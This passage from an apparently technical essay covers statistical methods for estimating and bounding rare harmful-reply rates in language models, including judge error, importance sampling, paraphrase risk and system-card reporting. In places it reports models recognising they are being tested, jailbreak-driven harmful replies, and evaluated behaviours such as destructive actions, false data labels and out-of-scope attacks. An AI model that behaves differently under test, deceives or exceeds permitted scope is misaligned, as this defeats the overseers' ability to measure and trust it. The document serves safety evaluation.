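The judge's flag rate is 101 times the true failure probability, and only about 1% of the flagged replies are failures. In 10,000 rollouts, the judge flags about ten replies, and there is a 90% chance that none of them is a failure.

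With a perfect judge, directly sampling n rollouts estimates a small failure probability p with a standard error of about √(p/n). If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless replies, it adds about f to the estimate. This error exceeds the sampling error once n is above p/f², which for this judge is ten rollouts.

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged (p = 10⁻⁵) | Share of flags that are real | Flagged rate ÷ p | Rollouts after which judge error exceeds sampling error |
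|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 101 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 11 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 2 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 91% | 1.1 | 10 million |

Importance sampling has the same problem, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags a reply. Take the earlier proposal that fails in 10% of its replies. In 1,000 rollouts, about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴, together contribute the correct 10⁻⁵ to the estimate. The 900 harmless replies have an average weight of 1.1, and if the judge flags 0.1% of them, each false flag adds about 0.0011. About 41% of runs contain no false flag and give roughly the right estimate. The other runs give estimates more than a hundred times too high, and the average over all runs is 0.00101, the probability that the judge flags a reply.

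Comparing the result with direct sampling would not expose the judge's errors if the same judge scored both. Angell and colleagues used one judge for their importance-sampling estimates and their direct counts, so the agreement between the two shows that the sampling works but doesn't establish that the flagged replies are harmful.

### How often safety judges are wrong

Published checks of judges have found error rates much higher than 0.1%. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, people relabelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 harmless replies (14%) and missed 3 of the 186 harmful ones (1.6%). In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 replies and found 10 false flags and 26 missed failures. The published precision implies that about 75 of the replies were harmless, so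 the judge flagged about 13% of those and missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

These samples are full of harmful and borderline replies, so a judge should do much better on ordinary traffic, where most replies are plainly harmless. But to show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 100,000 harmless replies, people would have to check about 300,000 of those replies and find no false flags.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the largest check, with 6,642 human labels on replies to harmful requests, many of them produced by jailbreak attacks. The StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, had flagged all of these replies. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. The paper's printed percentages are reversed, but its statement that the lowest harm ratings were the most common supports the counts. On a balanced subset, four other judges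 did little better than chance.

That result makes the judges look worse than they are, because the sample leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It still shows that flagged replies need checking and that a second judge may not be enough. When all or nearly all of the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining judge usually did too. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on replies that all the others got wrong.

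### Correcting for known error rates

If r is the share of failures that the judge catches, the flagged rate is rp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

p = (flagged rate − f)/(r − f).

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.00101 − 0.001)/0.999, or about 10⁻⁵. But the tester has to estimate f, the judge's false-positive rate. If people check the judge's verdicts on 1,000 harmless replies, they will find one false flag on average. There is a 37% chance that they find none, in which case the correction subtracts nothing and the estimate stays at about 10⁻³. There is a 26% chance that they find two or more, which makes the estimate negative.

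With m checked replies, the standard error of f is about √(f/m). Reducing it to p requires checking f/p² replies, or ten million, and the corrected estimate would still have a relative error of at least 100%. If people labelled ten million random replies, they could measure p with a relative error of 10% and wouldn't need the judge.

The correction works well for common outcomes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. In one of its examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval 0.1 wide, but that width is 10,000 times the p in the running example. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) makes a similar allowance when deciding whether a model passes a threshold. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*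 (2026) reduces the number of human labels, but the misinformation rate in its test on news headlines was 55%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits on the judge's error rates, which is more realistic than assuming exact values. But when failures are rare, even tight limits allow a wide range of failure probabilities. If the flagged rate is 0.101% and the false-positive rate f is known to be between 0.09% and 0.11%, the failure probability p could be anywhere from 0 to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

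Pinterest has the closest thing to a working method for estimating rare events with imperfect labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates what share of views goes to posts that break a policy. The method samples posts in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score, labels them with a language model, and reweights the results. In production, the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

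Dobi and colleagues found that false flags matter far more than missed violations when violations are rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a labeller that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other posts overestimates the rate by 90%. They therefore tune the labeller mainly to avoid false flags. They also measure its error rates on posts sampled the same way as the main sample, because popular or risky posts may be harder to label. They say a bigger sample doesn't make the result more convincing when label quality is the limiting factor.

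### Checking the flagged replies

The tester can avoid estimating f by having people check every flagged reply and counting only the confirmed failures. Better sampling greatly reduces the number of replies they have to check. At p = 10⁻⁵, collecting 100 real failures by direct sampling would take ten million rollouts, and people would have to check about 10,100 flagged replies. With the proposal, it would take 1,000 rollouts and about 101 checks. More checks would be needed if the altered model also wrote more harmless replies that look harmful. If only 22% of flags were real, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people would have to check about 460 replies.

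Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers rechecked 90 of the labels they had bought and agreed with 95%. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of false flags, direct sampling would produce 500 false failures alongside the 100 real ones. With the proposal, fewer than 5% of runs would contain any false failures. One that did appear would have about 11,000 times the weight of a typical real failure, so it would be easy to spot and a second reviewer could check it.

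Checking flagged replies does not find the failures that the judge missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handle customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a judge catches 20% of individual failures, the estimate is five times too low even after a perfect review of the flagged replies. The upper bound from 10,000 unflagged rollouts rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻³, and if nobody knows what share the judge catches, there is no bound. False flags only make an upper bound higher than necessary.

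To show that missed failures add less than 10⁻⁵ to p, people would have to read about 300,000 random unflagged replies from the target and find no failures. Checking unflagged replies from the proposal takes much less reading. If 10% of the proposal's replies are failures and the judge catches 80% of them, 300 unflagged replies will contain about six or seven missed failures. But this check measures how well the judge recognises the proposal's failures, which may be easier or harder to spot than the target's.

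### How much rewording matters

In the paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues, the language model Grok-3 wrote 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4's estimated elicitation probability was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 0.19, about 200,000 times as high, for the paraphrase "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" If users were equally likely to send any of the 26 versions, the average probability would be at least 0.007, and measuring the original request more precisely would not reveal this.

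The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues also directly sampled 100 replies to each version of 100 requests.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, original wording | Requests with a harmful reply, riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The judge reads the request as well as the reply, so rewording a request could also change the judge's labels, but probably not enough to explain differences this large. An estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request in other words. Sampling several wordings works better, provided that the sample roughly matches how users word the request.

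### Test prompts and real traffic

Benchmark prompts are not a sample of what users send. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries from a public chat collection. Measured by shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity score of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. Kaur notes that the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, since the comparison covers only ordinary use.

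A mismatch between test prompts and users' prompts can matter more than sampling error. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of prompt, and always fails on it. If that kind makes up one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 1,000 prompts from users, even a perfect estimate of the failure rate on test prompts would be a hundred times lower than the rate for users. Forecasts that extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment have the same weakness.

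Replaying real conversations reduces the error from unrepresentative prompts. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5-fold between OpenAI models, the replay by Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time on the same categories. The replay's forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

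The worst forecast was for use of the browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 21 times as high, a gap far too large to be sampling error. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, such as how the tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. These comparisons don't measure judge error, because the same judge labelled the replayed and the real conversations.

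In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same approach with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which outside auditors can use. For five OpenAI models, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

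### Many replies to a few prompts

Splitting 10,000 rollouts into 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, as in the earlier example, also weakens the bound from a test with no failures. If the replies were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, the test has effectively only 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

Most cases lie in between. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which treats the prompts' elicitation probabilities as draws from a beta distribution. It gives the following bounds for this test.

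| Correlation between replies to the same prompt | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 0.58% |
| 1 | 3.0% |

A test without failures can't show which row applies, because every label is the same. The last row is safe in every case because, for any given p, a test is most likely to find no failures when each prompt either always fails or never fails. A tester who knows nothing about the correlation should therefore divide 3 by the number of prompts, not the number of replies.

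Published results often omit the data needed for this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave a harmful reply to 4 of 328 prompts. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply, which is what users experience.

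### Models that recognise a test

No test can bound the failure rate of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real users. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in alignment tests, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use, so replay removes most of the obvious clues.

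### Comparing models on the same test

Defenders of precise estimates can reply that a developer often only needs to know which of two models is safer. If the developer tests both models on the same prompts and uses the same judge, many of the errors should cancel.

For averages over many prompts, this is partly true. In the paraphrase experiment, switching to the riskiest wording raised every model's rate but left the three models in the same order. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models on each kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use, which is useful but far from perfect.

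Comparing models on a single request is much less reliable. When three models were asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest estimated elicitation probability, at zero. When each model was given its riskiest paraphrase of that request, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest, at 14%, about a hundred times that of either other model.

When comparing two models, judge errors cancel only if the judge treats both alike, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and up to 58% accurate on a larger Gemma model's replies. In one of the paper's comparisons of attacks, the attack with the highest success rate according to the judge had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. *Validating the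 Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines differences of 2, 7 and 17 percentage points between experimental conditions. If each condition's rate could be wrong by up to five points, only the largest difference would be certain to keep its direction.

Judge errors make it harder to compare two models' rates of rare failures, even when the judge has the same error rate on both. Suppose one model fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ and another at 2 × 10⁻⁵. With a perfect judge, a tester needs about 1.9 million rollouts of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, the flagged rates are 0.101% and 0.102%, and the tester needs about 125 million. If the judge wrongly flags 0.100% of one model's harmless replies and 0.102% of the other's, the gap between those error rates is twice the real difference in failure rates and could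 reverse the ranking.

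## Can a small budget give a guarantee, or only an estimate?

Suppose the judge makes no mistakes and the test prompts match those of real users. The remaining dispute is about what 10,000 labels can establish when the failure rate may be one in 100,000.

The methods give different kinds of answer. A point estimate is a best guess at p, which can be useful even if nobody knows how wrong it might be. A forecast predicts something that hasn't happened yet, such as the number of failures next month, so it is uncertain even when p is known exactly. Only an upper confidence bound gives a guarantee, which holds wherever the failures lie.

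### Why no method beats counting in the worst case

Suppose a target model has so many possible rollouts that each one is extremely improbable. Someone marks each possible rollout as a failure with probability ε, independently of the others, so the total probability of the marked rollouts is almost exactly ε. A tester who doesn't know the marks has probability ε of finding a failure with each new rollout, however they choose it. Surrogates, proposal distributions and earlier results don't help, because the marks follow no pattern.

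The chance that n different rollouts are all clean is therefore (1 − ε)^n, the same as in direct sampling. If a method certifies the model after n clean rollouts, this is also its chance of certifying wrongly. Keeping that chance to 5% takes about 3/ε rollouts, or 300,000 when ε is 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 rollouts, the tester has at most a 9.5% chance of finding any failure, so they can't reliably tell this model from one that never fails. Access to the weights doesn't help if the judge alone decides what counts as a failure, because the weights contain no information about the judge's marks.

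Corso and colleagues point out that proving a black box free of failures may take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. Kaur regards it as an open question whether adaptive red teaming can do better than 1/p for rare harms. In the worst case it can't, but for real models the answer depends on how much structure their failures have and how much of it the tester knows. Kaur also warns that if a model recognises the test and adopts one strategy throughout, every result depends on that choice, so further probing adds little information.

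Harmful replies resemble one another, and models tend to fail on related prompts, so real failures are not scattered at random. But any method that needs fewer queries than direct sampling must assume some structure of this kind.

| Approach | What it delivers | Assumption behind the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests, fixed or sequential | Upper confidence bound | None, and no saving on a clean test |
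| Active testing | Estimate | The surrogate gives high scores to the prompts that fail |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | The proposal often produces every kind of failure that contributes much to p |
| Splitting | Estimate | A score rises before the failure, and the copies become varied enough |
| Internal activations | Estimate | The fitted distribution keeps its shape in the tail |
| Extrapolation across prompts | Forecast | The riskiest prompts stay on the line, and users' prompts resemble the test's |
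| Extrapolation across models | Estimate | The log failure rate stays on the line as far as the target |

A good track record offers weaker assurance. ALE, the extrapolation method of Reichherzer and colleagues, came within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of 41 failure rates. If the next rate were drawn at random from the same population, ALE would have about a 90% chance of being that accurate again. But all 41 rates came from short pieces of code written by versions of one model, so a developer worried about a different kind of failure can't assume the 90% figure applies.

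### The interval around a weighted estimate

Testers often report an importance-sampling estimate with a normal 95% interval,

estimate ± 1.96 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n weighted labels. In the earlier example with two failure modes, such an interval missed the true rate because the sample lacked one of them.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that an estimate can be far too low and still have a narrow interval, even in one dimension. Suppose a system's input follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails on inputs above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the upper region draws inputs from a normal distribution centred on 4. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will almost certainly be close to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an interval of about 4% on either side. The true failure probability is 1.4 × 10⁻³,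 about 44 times higher.

In a two-dimensional test with failures in two regions, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, but the relative error calculated from its own samples was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

The same problem occurs with language models. In tests by Reichherzer and colleagues, the upper ends of the two importance-sampling intervals for the rarer encryption failure were only 2.0% and 2.6% of the directly counted rate. The researchers warn that their intervals cannot cover forms of failure absent from the batch. Extrapolation's 95% intervals were consistent with the direct count for only 7 of the 12 failure rates on complete functions, compared with 10 and 9 for the two versions of importance sampling.

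Lower bounds are much easier to guarantee than upper bounds. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed 20p at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above p. Dividing any importance-sampling estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, however bad the proposal distribution is. No corresponding rule exists for an upper bound, because an unbiased estimate can be close to zero in nearly every test.

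### Drawing some whole rollouts from the target

The tester can limit the damage from a bad proposal by mixing it with the target. Before each rollout, the tester picks the target with probability α and an unsafe model otherwise. If P(x) and U(x) are the two models' probabilities for rollout x, the mixture's probability is

Q(x) = αP(x) + (1 − α)U(x).

This is at least αP(x), so the importance weight P(x)/Q(x) is at most 1/α. The mixture's failure probability is likewise at least αp. If n draws from the mixture contain no failures, the rule of three puts the mixture's failure probability below 3/n, and therefore

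p ≤ 3/(αn).

With α at one half and 10,000 rollouts, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁴, twice what direct sampling would give. This is the bound that the roughly αn rollouts from the target would give alone. The unsafe model's rollouts don't lower it, because the failures that matter might be ones that the unsafe model never produces.

This limit applies even when sampling finds failures. If the unsafe model fails in 10% of its replies, the mixture will produce about 500 failures and a precise estimate of 10⁻⁵. But a bound that makes no assumption about the proposal must still allow for an unseen kind of failure with a weight of 2, so it stays near 6 × 10⁻⁴.

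The limit on the weights also holds only if the tester chooses a model once for the whole rollout. If the tester instead mixes models token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, the limit rises to 1/α^T after T mixed tokens, so a test with no failures gives p ≤ 3/(α^T n). With α at one half and 10,000 rollouts, this bound is above 1 after twelve tokens.

### Buying a real upper bound with an assumption

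Arief and colleagues get an upper bound that accounts for every failure by assuming that failures are monotone. This means that if a car crashes in one situation, it also crashes in every situation at least as extreme in all respects.

Suppose that only how hard the car ahead brakes varies, and that it follows a standard normal distribution. Assume also that if the test car is safe at one level of braking, it is safe at all gentler levels. One safe run with braking at 4.3 standard deviations above average then rules out failure at any gentler level, so the failure probability is at most the chance of harder braking, which is 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling would need about 350,000 runs without a failure to give a similar bound.

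When several things vary, their method, Deep-PrAE, works as follows:

1. The tester runs the system in a first batch of situations, chosen by any method that produces plenty of failures.
2. Each safe run shows that a box of situations is safe, namely all those no more extreme in any respect.
3. The tester treats everything outside the boxes as a failure. This region contains all the real failures, so its probability is at least p.
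4. The tester estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. Since the region is known, the tester can find the most likely point in each part of it and centre a proposal there, so that no part is missing.

Step 4 needs no further runs of the system. But the boxes leave a jagged boundary, which requires many proposals. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary, then shift that boundary until everything the network labels safe lies inside the boxes. In one setting of their driving test, this reduced the number of proposals from 5,644 to 42.

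In the two-dimensional test, the upper and lower bounds contained the true probability at every level of rarity, including one of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. In the driving test, an automated car followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds, and 15 random draws determined the leading driver's accelerations. With 10,000 samples for each method, direct sampling produced no crashes. Arief and colleagues calculate that their method could check whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 runs, in about 400 seconds, while direct sampling would take 3.7 months. But they describe the driving task as only close to monotone, so their proof doesn't strictly cover it.

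*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, points out that even a "black box" here has a known input distribution, which the tester can change. Someone testing a language model seldom knows the exact distribution of users' prompts. A larger obstacle is that prompts have no obvious order from mild to extreme. In the paraphrase experiment by Angell and colleagues, a slight rewording could raise the risk enormously, so a clean result on one wording does little to rule out failures on similar ones. Arief and colleagues suggest training a network to map inputs into a space where failures are monotone, but the guarantee would then depend on that mapping.

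### Certificates for language models

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the elicitation probability of one prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at each token, and explore the branches that look both probable and harmful, using a direction in the model's activations to estimate harm. When the judge flags a partial reply, they add its exact probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch. Unexplored branches can only add to the true probability, so the total never exceeds it. The bound is still valid if the direction is badly chosen, though it is weaker.

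This requires that once a reply counts as harmful, it still does whatever text follows. The keyword lists used in most of the experiments meet this condition, but a judge that reads whole replies might change its verdict after a retraction.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, their tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful reply. Direct sampling with the same budget gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%, which corresponds to about 70 clean replies. Together, the two results leave a range of five orders of magnitude. The tree search improves only the lower bound, and the upper bound still comes from direct sampling, so the search can prove a model unsafe but not safe.

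*Lumos* (2025) certifies lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe reply for two small models, but the bounds are far apart. With 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks per prompt, the highest lower bound for Qwen3-4B was 79%, so up to 21% of replies could be unsafe. For one plain prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, the bounds were 8% and 100%.

### Dividing 10,000 labels

A tester can get both an estimate and a guarantee by dividing the budget into three parts. The tester uses a pilot batch to choose the proposal, a fresh batch from that proposal to compute the estimate, and a reserve of plain random tests to compute the bound. The second batch has to be fresh because choosing a proposal that happened to do well in the pilot and then reusing its results biases the estimate.

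The table assumes p = 10⁻⁵ and a proposal that fails in 10% of its replies, with equal weights.

| Pilot | Estimation batch | Random reserve | Relative error of the estimate | 95% upper bound if the reserve is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 316% (direct sampling) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 9.5% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6.7% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3.9% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
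| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 3.4% | none |

The second row looks like the best use of the budget. Using 2,000 labels for the estimate loosens the bound by only a quarter. A bigger estimation batch would reduce an error that is already small compared with the risk of missing a failure mode, and it would take labels from the only part of the test that doesn't depend on the proposal. A tester who has many settings to compare, or whose proposal has very unequal weights, might reasonably use more labels for the first two parts.

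If the reserve contains no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. If the tester also assumes that the proposal produces every important kind of failure, the estimated rate is 10⁻⁵, give or take about 19%. The bound is 37 times the estimate, and dividing the 10,000 labels differently can't close most of that gap without an assumption.

The reserve can also show that an estimate is too low. If the estimate is 10⁻⁵ and it is correct, 8,000 random rollouts have only a 0.3% chance of containing two or more failures, so seeing two would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. But the check is weak, because even if the true rate is ten times the estimate, two or more failures will appear only 19% of the time.

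### Testing twenty kinds of failure

Developers usually report many kinds of failure at once. If a tester gives separate 95% bounds for twenty kinds, and the errors are independent, there can be a 64% chance that at least one bound is too low. Limiting the joint error to 5% means allowing each test only 0.25%. For a clean test, the calculation becomes

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.0025 ≈ −6,

so the bound is about 6/n instead of 3/n, and each kind needs twice as many rollouts. To show that one kind has a rate below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 clean rollouts, and showing it for each of twenty takes about 60,000 per kind. If every kind also needs its own prompts, 10,000 labels provide only 500 each, and the bound for each kind is 1.2%.

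The correction is unnecessary if the judge checks the same rollouts for all twenty kinds of failure and finds none. The combined failure rate is then below 3/n with 95% confidence, and the rate of any single kind can't exceed it.

### What developers print

A reader can calculate these bounds only if the developer reports the number of runs. Reichherzer and colleagues cite the system card for OpenAI's o1 model (the safety report published with it), where a monitor flagged 0.17% of replies to about 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive. Those roughly 170 flags put the flagged rate between about 0.15% and 0.20%. Reichherzer and colleagues also cite an evaluation of an OpenAI model trained against scheming, which found no cases of one misbehaviour in 2,800 rollouts, giving an upper bound of 0.11%.

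OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not always give the number of runs behind a zero result. A table of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces gives rates of 0.0% for destructive actions, weakening security and circumventing restrictions, without the number of runs or any bounds. The smallest nonzero entry for any model is 0.2%. If that represents a single run, there were around 500 runs, and a count of zero would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. In another test, also reported without the number of runs, GPT-6 Astra made no attempt to get around a second model that blocks unsafe commands.

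Other parts of the card give exact counts. The bounds in the last column follow from those counts, treating the runs as independent.

| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| No flags at the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 | 0.0055% |
| 34 flags at the second-highest severity or above, same test | 54,218 | 0.084% |
| No false data labels when the prompt explained the harm (Apollo Research) | 20,000 | 0.015% |
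| 17 false data labels in the ordinary version (Apollo Research) | 10,000 | 0.26% |
| 2 attacks outside the permitted scope, after the rules more explicitly barred internet access (UK AI Security Institute) | 500 | 1.3% |
| 0.0% destructive actions in simulated workplaces | Not given | Cannot be calculated |

The card does give 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning is right, but without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether a 0.0% result rules out a failure rate of one in 100 or one in 10,000.

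In a preliminary review of nine earlier developer documents, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the nine reported how strongly results from related prompts were correlated. Kaur proposes that developers publish the count and the number of trials for each kind of harm, along with the unit of analysis, the number of replies per prompt and the upper bound. If a harm is so rare that a test with no harmful outcomes can't certify the model, the developer should say so in the report and name the other evidence it relies on.
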